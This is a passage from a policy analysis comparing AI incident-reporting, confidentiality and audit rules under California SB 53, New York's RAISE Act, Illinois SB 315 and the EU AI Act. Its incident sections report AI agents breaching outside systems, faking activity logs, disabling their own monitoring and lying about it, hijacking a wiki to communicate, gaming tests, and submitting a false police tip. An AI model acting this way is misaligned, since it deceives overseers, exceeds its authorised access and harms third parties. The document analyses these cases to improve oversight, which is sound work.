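Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. An assessment of an unreleased model could reveal to rivals what the model can do months before it goes on sale, and perhaps which research methods worked. Most of this information loses its value quickly, so California could protect it by releasing each summary a year later, or once the model is on the market. Delay also works for many security flaws, and researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give its maker time to fix it before they publish. Instructions that would still be dangerous after a delay,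 such as a way of making a pathogen, should stay secret, but the company could still disclose that its model had produced them and how the company responded.

Someone other than the company also needs to decide whether a secrecy claim is genuine, as the Environmental Protection Agency does under the chemical law of 1986. The EU recently adopted a procedure that could serve as a model for AI. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can require a company to justify each secrecy claim, document by document, and to supply a redacted version with a short description of each redaction. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential. It can also decide to disclose information over the company's objection, because the information isn't secret or because there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The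 company then gets at least a week's notice.

The procedure applies only once the Commission has opened a case that could lead to a fine, and it is mainly used to decide which parts of other people's documents the accused company may see. It does not cover routine model reports. Extending it to them would give officials more work, but probably a manageable amount while so few companies make models with systemic risk.

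## When an AI incident must be reported

The rules on who may read an incident report matter only if a company has to write one. SB 53 requires a report only for a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
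2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

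New York's definition is the same, and so is the one in Illinois's SB 315, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

The first and third kinds of incident require a death or a physical injury. The second presumably requires harm on the scale described in the definition of catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can occur before anyone is harmed, and a company could dispute almost every part of its definition.

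This fits poorly with the California legislature's reasons for requiring reports. The legislature found that timely reporting would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged in frontier models, and a dangerous capability can emerge well before anyone dies from it. The 1986 chemical law has a simpler trigger, the release of a listed substance, whether or not it has made anyone ill.

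Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider would struggle to report the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, because the evidence is usually inside the company.

### Deadlines and contents

The EU's AI Act sets no fixed deadline for reports on general-purpose models, so the last column of the table gives the deadlines in the voluntary code of practice.

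| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Starts when the company | Discovers the incident | Determines that it occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
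| First report | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its role, response, advice to authorities |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

The starting point can matter as much as the number of days. Suppose engineers find signs on 1 March that a model has deceived the company's monitoring, and the company concludes on 20 March that this was a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's text, the report is due on 4 March if the early signs supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and otherwise on 23 March. California's law gives the company 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The company could argue that it didn't discover the incident until 20 March, so the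 report would be due on 4 April.

Under the 24-hour rule, which is the same in both states, the company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police. This does not have to be the office that receives ordinary reports. Neither law requires the company to warn the people in danger, or to tell an organisation that the company's model has broken into its computers.

A report in either state can be only a few sentences long. If the company later learns that the incident was worse than it thought, it may file an amended report but does not have to. New York's office could change this, because the law expressly lets it make rules about information on what happens after a critical safety incident.

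### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act's definition, which *Serious Incident (AI Definition)* summarises, covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

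- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to require a report, and so is serious property damage of far less than $1 billion. The model does not have to be on sale when the incident happens, since a recital of the Act refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

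The code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because an attack may still be spreading. Another article of the Act sets separate deadlines of 15, ten and two days for high-risk AI systems, according to Latham & Watkins, and people easily confuse the two sets.

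The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that the code also requires signatories to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. Unlike the two state laws, the code requires a root cause analysis, which must be included in the final report and cover what the model produced, what led it to do so and which safeguards failed.

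In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal, a law firm network, compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

The EU's rules are unclear about whether companies must report every cybersecurity breach. The code sets a deadline for reporting breaches, but it adopts the Act's definition of a serious incident, and breaches are not among the four outcomes in that definition. A company could argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also seriously harmed critical infrastructure or someone's health, property or rights. The Act also gives little indication of how much harm counts as "serious".

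### If a thief takes the weights and nobody is hurt

If a criminal group copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model, it can run the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can try to remove the model's safeguards. Even if nobody has been harmed yet, police, banks and hospitals would want to know about the theft before the group uses the model.

In California and New York, the company would probably not have to report the theft. The first category requires a death or injury. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and both laws count intangible property. But the second category also requires the model itself to do something on the list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, and in this case humans stole the weights. The answer might be different if the model had copied itself out of the company, since evading its developer's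 control is on the list. Even then, the developer could argue that it had lost no property because it still had the original weights.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had a better rule for this case. Its definition of a reportable incident covered the theft, accidental release or "escape" of model weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's.

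In the EU, a company that has signed the code's safety chapter has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the theft of model weights. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, would have to decide whether the theft seriously harmed property or led to another outcome listed in the Act. The EU's regime is the only one of the three likely to produce a report in time to prevent harm.

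### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally when the breach occurred. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

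The event was the first widely known case of an AI company's models attacking another company on their own. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports under SB 53, said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a required report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the details had instead come from OpenAI and from outside investigators whose access the company had limited.

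Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth depends on three points.

One condition for reporting is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, because the models bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the models might have just used every available means to solve the task, and when the article appeared nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide their actions. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an assessment which, according to Mission Local, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger, because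 OpenAI was the obvious reader of those logs.

The deception must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The models were in an evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because the evaluation measured hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed it to test whether the models would deceive the company or attack a real business. Their reading seems better, because if any test of hacking ability excused any misconduct during the test, the law would not require companies to report some of the most informative failures.

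The hardest condition to meet is that the event must have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do, and this event fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

They understate the case for the other side. The July event seems to have involved two kinds of conduct listed in the definition, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, so it fell short mainly in scale. OpenAI also called the incident unprecedented and wrote that it implied "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". A company that had thought such an attack unlikely would have good reason to raise its estimate of the risk.

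SB 53 does not say what the increase in risk should be measured against. The baseline could be the previous model, the company's last assessment or what the public believed. The company initially chooses the comparison, and it does not have to explain to Cal OES why it decided not to report. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or what an incident implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. The report is supposed to help uncover that information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it.

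The original RAISE Act might have produced a different result. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act's reportable incidents included a frontier model doing something on its own that no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. Neither required deception. The company would still have needed "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but the increase did not have to be "material". Without the amendment, the act would have taken effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it could have been in force by July 2026.

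Lawyers also disagree about whether the incident was reportable under the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers dispute that the Act applies. One possible obstacle to applying it is that a prototype used only for research may not count as being on the EU market. That argument would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol once it was on sale in Europe.

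According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily insufficient and requested more information. It asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer. The Commission can therefore request details even when it is unclear whether a company had to report an incident, whereas SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand them.

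### Who learned of the other incidents, and when

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public typically learned of them months later. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but it decided when to publish and how much to include.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 did not clearly require a report to anyone, since there was no known injury and the fourth category has so many conditions. Even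 a report to Cal OES might not have reached the Australian government, because the law does not include foreign governments among the bodies with which the office may share incident reports. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may have imposed their own duties.

OpenAI did file an official report on a German case, though perhaps late. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send messages to each other. The public learned of this in September from Reuters. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but would not say when. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay or only after journalists had found the story.

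OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. The two cases suggest that the EU's broader definition leads companies to report some incidents but leaves them considerable discretion over which ones.

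Anthropic's record raises the different problem of how long a company can take to notice an incident. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

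In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

No AI law clearly required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so this one may not have passed 10^26 operations, the threshold below which SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, because if a company discovers an incident two months late, even a 72-hour deadline starts only then. The code's requirement to search for incidents, and to give outsiders a way to report them, is more useful here.

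The closest match to the fourth category came in October, when OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The behavior looks like deception and subversion of monitoring, but OpenAI could still argue that a benign cause would mean no material increase in catastrophic risk. This works against the law's purpose of revealing unexpected dangers, because the less a company understands about why its model misbehaved, the more easily it can say that the incident demonstrated nothing.

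Officials do not seem to know how well the law is working. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The public learned about nearly all of the events described here because a company, a victim or a journalist disclosed them.

### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report the theft of a model or a loss of control over one even if nobody is hurt. They would also require a report of any information that would change what officials or the public believe about the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception would be enough to require a report, but would not be necessary. They justify the lower threshold on the grounds that a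 report of a few lines takes little work, so the requirement can cover many kinds of event, and legislators can keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

US Representative Greg Casar called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" at the federal level, along with independent testing (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July incident.

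**Models still in training or testing.** OpenAI made its own request to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August, a month after disclosing the incident. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

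The proposal would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. Because it uses the word "could", a company would not have to wait for actual damage, and the duty to monitor would address late discovery. But the definition is narrowly fitted to the event that had just embarrassed OpenAI. It would not cover the theft of OpenAI's own weights, a model that deceived its developer without touching anyone else's data, a false tip sent through a public form, or a test showing that a model could help make a new pathogen.

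Critical safety incidents under SB 53 can involve unreleased models, and the law's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. In Cal OES's view, the July event fell outside the reporting requirement because it did not meet the threshold for such an incident. The law does leave a gap for models in mid-training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could say that a model that misbehaved at 8 × 10^25 operations was not yet a frontier model. Extending the law to models in training would close this gap, but it would achieve little without a wider list of incidents.

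Companies could group less urgent events into periodic reports, filed every few months. METR has argued that periodic reporting saves time and avoids rushed assessments just before a release, and Arnold and Llerena think it would suit many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. California and New York already have a channel for this in the regular summaries of risk from internal use. Legislators could require each summary to list cases in which a model got round a restriction, even if the company stopped the model before it did any damage. This would give officials some idea of trends, which they cannot get from single reports of rare disasters.

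**Fuller follow-up.** A date and a short description leave most of the important questions open. Arnold and Llerena list many that remained after OpenAI's first announcement, among them:

- how secure the test environment was, and what instructions and incentives the models had;
- how the models' safeguards differed from those in public products;
- how OpenAI detected the breach, and how long this took;
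- whether there had been similar incidents before;
- when OpenAI told those affected;
- what would have to change before testing resumed.

Arnold and Llerena want state offices to have the power to set more detailed requirements and to investigate. New York's office can probably set such requirements under its rulemaking power, but California would need to amend its law. The EU's code already requires answers to several of the questions, through its updates and root cause analysis. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to warn the public and other vulnerable companies, for instance when a software flaw affects many of them. Requiring developers to tell the victim directly would be simpler, and would have mattered more to the Australian government and the Philadelphia police than a confidential report to California's government.

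### The case against a low threshold

Cal OES has defended a high threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary breaches. If a criminal tricks an Anthropic accountant into revealing a password, the state learns nothing about frontier models from a report. But in the July event an AI company's models carried out the attack, which is about as relevant to the law's purpose as a cybersecurity incident can be. A reporting threshold can exclude ordinary breaches and still cover that attack.

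The number of reports is a more serious worry. METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks, and a large developer may run thousands of agents at a time. If every attempt to get round a restriction had to be reported, a small state office would receive far more reports than it could read, and might overlook the few that mattered. Companies would also have an incentive to protect themselves by sending vague reports of everything.

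The cases published in 2026 suggest that Cal OES could manage the reports required under a moderate threshold. OpenAI had published 19 cases by October. If five companies each reported that many a year, Cal OES would receive 95 short reports annually. The true number would probably be higher, since OpenAI published only cases it found and chose to disclose. But at a few sentences per case, the reports would become a serious burden to read only if there were many times more of them.

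Reporting could also slow the response to an emergency, when the engineers who understand the incident are busy trying to stop it. New York's 72-hour deadline is short for a complex investigation. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring only a simple notice at first and a thorough report once the company has resolved the incident. The EU's code works roughly this way.

The strongest objection to a low threshold is that it may punish the companies that look hardest for problems, as publishing risk assessments may. California's and New York's rules already have this flaw, because the duty to report begins only when a company discovers something, but making more events reportable would worsen it. A minimum standard for monitoring would help, as OpenAI's proposal and the EU's code recognise. It would also help to treat reports as information rather than admissions of guilt, because companies that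 expect a lawsuit after every honest report will have their lawyers read the definition of a reportable incident as narrowly as possible.

Legislators could set a workable threshold by borrowing the chemical law's test of whether something got out. A company would report whenever its model gained access to, or changed, someone else's system without permission. That would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the German wiki, but not the many attempts that a company's own controls stop. A separate category would cover the theft of model weights, whether or not it caused an injury. For deception inside the company, legislators could keep the fourth category but drop its last condition. A developer whose model had switched off its monitoring and lied about it would then no longer have to decide how much catastrophic risk this demonstrated before reporting it. The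 false tip to the Philadelphia police would remain a borderline case, because anyone may send a message through a public form.

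## How published claims can be checked

Outsiders can test some of what a company publishes. If a developer reports that its chatbot refuses to write phishing emails, a researcher can send the public model a thousand such requests and count the refusals. Outsiders can't repeat other tests without the company's help. For example, Anthropic ran some of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on a version without the extra safeguards in the public product. Outsiders also need access to a company's records to check claims that it followed its own framework or redacted only what it had to, and to find out what it left out.

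A legal right of access matters more for AI than it did under the 1986 chemical law, which worked without systematic audits. People who live near a chemical plant can take their own samples of the air and water, but outsiders have no comparable way to test an unreleased model.

### California and New York leave it to the company

SB 53 lets companies decide whether to use outside evaluators and requires them only to report the extent to which they did. In March 2025, the governor's working group asked legislators to consider establishing an independent third party to evaluate the models, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). SB 1047 would have required annual audits, but legislators dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 in the last round of amendments.

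Cal OES has no express power to inspect a developer, test a model or demand documents. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can investigate, and has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. But an investigator needs a reason to start, and in that case the companies involved had already made the incident public.

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan could not tell in August whether anyone was complying with SB 53, partly because the legislature had given no office the job of finding out. According to Mission Local, Bauer-Kahan called it "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. With thresholds that high, an official who receives no reports can't tell whether the companies had nothing to report or failed to report an incident.

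New York's act takes the same approach to outside evaluators and requires no audit either. Where the New York State Senate's text says that large developers "shall be assessed", it means that DFS will divide the cost of running the scheme among them, not that they will be audited.

The DFS office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act gives it no express power to inspect a company or test a model. The office can add publication requirements, as the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) sets out, but requiring companies to publish the results of an outside audit would stretch that power. A company that had never commissioned an audit would have nothing to publish, and could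 argue that the office had invented a duty to commission one.

A more modest rule would be easier to defend. The office could require each transparency report to name the outside evaluators and state what they tested, how long they had, which version of the model they used and who paid them. Readers could then confirm the account with the evaluators. Anything more technical would be difficult for the office at present, since it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

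### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats most of the California and New York rules and adds a compulsory audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result.

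The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the full text of any document that the company published with redactions. The auditor's report must contain:

- a finding on whether the company has "substantially complied";
- any material departures from the rules, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
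- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the method, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks, false statements and redactions. An auditor could therefore check things that nobody routinely checks in California, such as whether a redaction was necessary or whether a summary sent to the state matches the underlying assessment.

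Incident reporting is in a different section, so the audit doesn't directly cover whether the company reported every critical safety incident. An auditor could still examine this indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents, and the company must follow its framework.

The company must publish the audit report with a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact the report first. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and even on request the act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions, so the auditor is the only outsider with a right to see everything. A company could black out the report's harshest criticism if it could justify doing so on grounds such as trade secrets or cybersecurity, and it may also have bound the auditor to confidentiality. The following year's auditor could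 object to an improper redaction, but by then the public would have waited a year. Legislators could fix this with a small amendment requiring the auditor to state, in the published version, whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's view of the findings.

The security rules could also hinder audits. A company can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. This is sensible for a file that describes how to get past a model's biological safeguards, but an auditor who had to review hundreds of ordinary documents that way would work slowly and forget details. The act names nobody to settle disputes about which precautions are reasonable.

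Two smaller provisions also help with checking. Large developers must make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, so that researchers can collect and compare them by computer. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard requires comparable independent audits.

Californians and New Yorkers will also be able to read the Illinois audit reports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states. The Illinois audits may provide the checks that California's legislature removed from SB 53, though reports are unlikely before 2028.

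### Outside testers and official tests in the EU

The EU code of practice requires companies that have signed its safety and security chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. It doesn't require a yearly audit of the company. A company doesn't need the independent tests if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

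After release, a signatory must normally give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This access would let them repeat tests like those Anthropic ran on Opus 5.5 without the product's extra protection.

Testing a model and auditing a company can reveal different things. A tester might discover that a model gives useful help with a pathogen but not learn that the company's staff had warned about this a month earlier, which an auditor could find in the files without running a test. Illinois requires the audit and leaves the testing optional, while the code does roughly the reverse.

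The AI Act also gives officials powers that no American state office has. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. These powers also cover companies that never signed the code of practice, such as Meta.

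The public may see little of what officials learn this way, because the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover it. The EU requires more openness from social networks and other very large online platforms, which must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report under the Digital Services Act. European legislators therefore had a precedent for audits when they wrote the rules for AI models.

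| | Outside testing of models | Outside audit of the company | Officials' own power to check | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Optional | None | Cal OES has no express power | Company's statement of how far evaluators took part |
| New York, from January 2027 | Optional | None | DFS office can add reporting rules but has no express power to inspect | The same |
| Illinois | Optional | Yearly, from 2028 | State can obtain the redacted audit report | Redacted audit report and a summary |
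| European Union | Required of code signatories, with exceptions | No yearly audit | Commission can demand information; AI Office can evaluate models | Possibly a summary, under the code |

### Checking by consent

Until the Illinois audits begin, an outsider who wants to look inside an American AI company mostly has to ask. The investigation of the OpenAI incident by METR and Redwood Research is the best example so far of how much a company may agree to. OpenAI asked for the analysis and set limits on it. Two METR employees and one from Redwood, working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR (2026). The main terms were these:

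- **Period.** Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the researchers to 18 days of events, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Nearly all the data they analysed came from the last seven of those days.
- **Subject.** They could examine what the agents did and why. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's investigation and planned remedies were any good.
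- **Access.** OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of the agents' work, with their unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff.
- **Independence.** METR took no payment. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

This was real access, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) credited OpenAI with setting an excellent precedent. None of the state laws would have required the company to show anyone those records. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the arrangement also produced a 91-page public report within weeks of the incident, alongside a 37-page report from OpenAI.

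But the public also needed to know whether OpenAI had acted responsibly, and the terms excluded that question. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that their report barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures. It remained unclear what the company knew and when. Members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

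METR seems to want broader terms. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it argued that a thorough investigation should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active at the time. An Illinois auditor would be in a stronger position to do this, because the framework must cover safeguards, the audit must cover compliance with the framework, and the company can't negotiate a narrower scope. But an incident doesn't trigger an Illinois audit, so the yearly audit might come many months afterwards.

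Outside evaluators can get extensive access when several companies consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. xAI was not among the four, for whatever reason, although the state laws probably cover it. A system that relies on consent will tend to produce the most evidence about the companies that have the least to hide or mind scrutiny least, and readers could easily misread the lack of evidence about other companies as a sign that they are safer.

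### California tries again

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported. The order also convened four outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and told agencies to speed up work on two laws that Newsom had recently signed:

- SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk.
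- AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

These laws create a supply of checkers but little demand for them. The governor's office doesn't describe either law as requiring a frontier developer to undergo an assessment. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed an early version of the registry bill, which set minimum standards for AI audits that other state statutes call for. SB 53 doesn't call for any such audits. The registry could still prove useful quickly, because a developer looking for an auditor to meet Illinois's requirements might well start with a list that California had already vetted.

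The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations on 18 November, after consulting the experts and Cal OES. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they propose that:

- the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow;
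- companies should have to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies should report more kinds of incident, and should have verified plans for containing their models and shutting them down;
- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

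None of this binds any company, because the September order directs state agencies and the recommendations would need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on a bill, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Business groups fought SB 53, a far milder bill, until the end, so the final text could differ considerably from the recommendations.

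If the legislature adopted the first two proposals, it would reverse the main choice behind SB 53, under which a developer writes its own standard and reports on itself. The state would instead write the standard, and someone independent would check the results. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would also include many that train no models near the frontier, and they would probably need lighter rules.

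A week earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Ziosi and colleagues, with Scott Singer as lead writer. They warn that a government may entrench bad policies if it acts too early, but leaves people exposed to serious harm if it waits. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, and conclude that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which presumably means the evaluators, methods and institutions needed to check claims.

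This seems right, and it suggests that a state could start by training auditors, agreeing on methods and paying for trial audits, and decide later how safe a model has to be. Little of that early work would be wasted if the standards then changed. The guide overstates what the existing law does, though. Its summary describes the "trust but verify" approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 mostly empowers Cal OES to receive documents.

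### Should audits be compulsory?

The first practical objection to audits is that few specialists can judge whether a frontier model's safeguards work, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Since finishing their work on the guide, for example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, to OpenAI. Another contributor went to Cal OES.

However, the audits would need few people. If the law covers five developers and each audit takes ten people three months, the total is 150 person-months a year, or 12 to 13 people working full time. Not all of them need rare skills. An ordinary auditor can find out whether a company ran the trial it promised, who approved the release, and whether the published figures match the records. Specialists are needed mainly to judge whether the trial was a good one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois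 Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. The shortage seems a good reason to delay audits in this way, but not to give them up altogether.

The lack of agreed standards is a harder problem. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is little agreement yet on what those are for frontier AI safety. The act partly avoids this problem by having auditors measure a company against the rules and its own framework. This works well for Company A in the earlier example, which promised a laboratory trial with 100 novices before each release, because the auditor can ask to see the trial. Company B promised only that senior staff would consider the evidence, so minutes of a meeting would be enough for the auditor to conclude that it had substantially complied.

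A clean report on Company B could do harm, because many readers would take it to mean that the company's models are safe. Newsom's earlier worry about a false sense of security applies at least as well here. New York's requirement for detailed frameworks may incidentally reduce the problem, since a company that uses the same framework in every state will give the Illinois auditor more specific promises to check. The state baseline standards proposed in California's November recommendations would reduce it further. Until either change takes effect, auditors should state plainly at the front of each report that they checked compliance, not safety.

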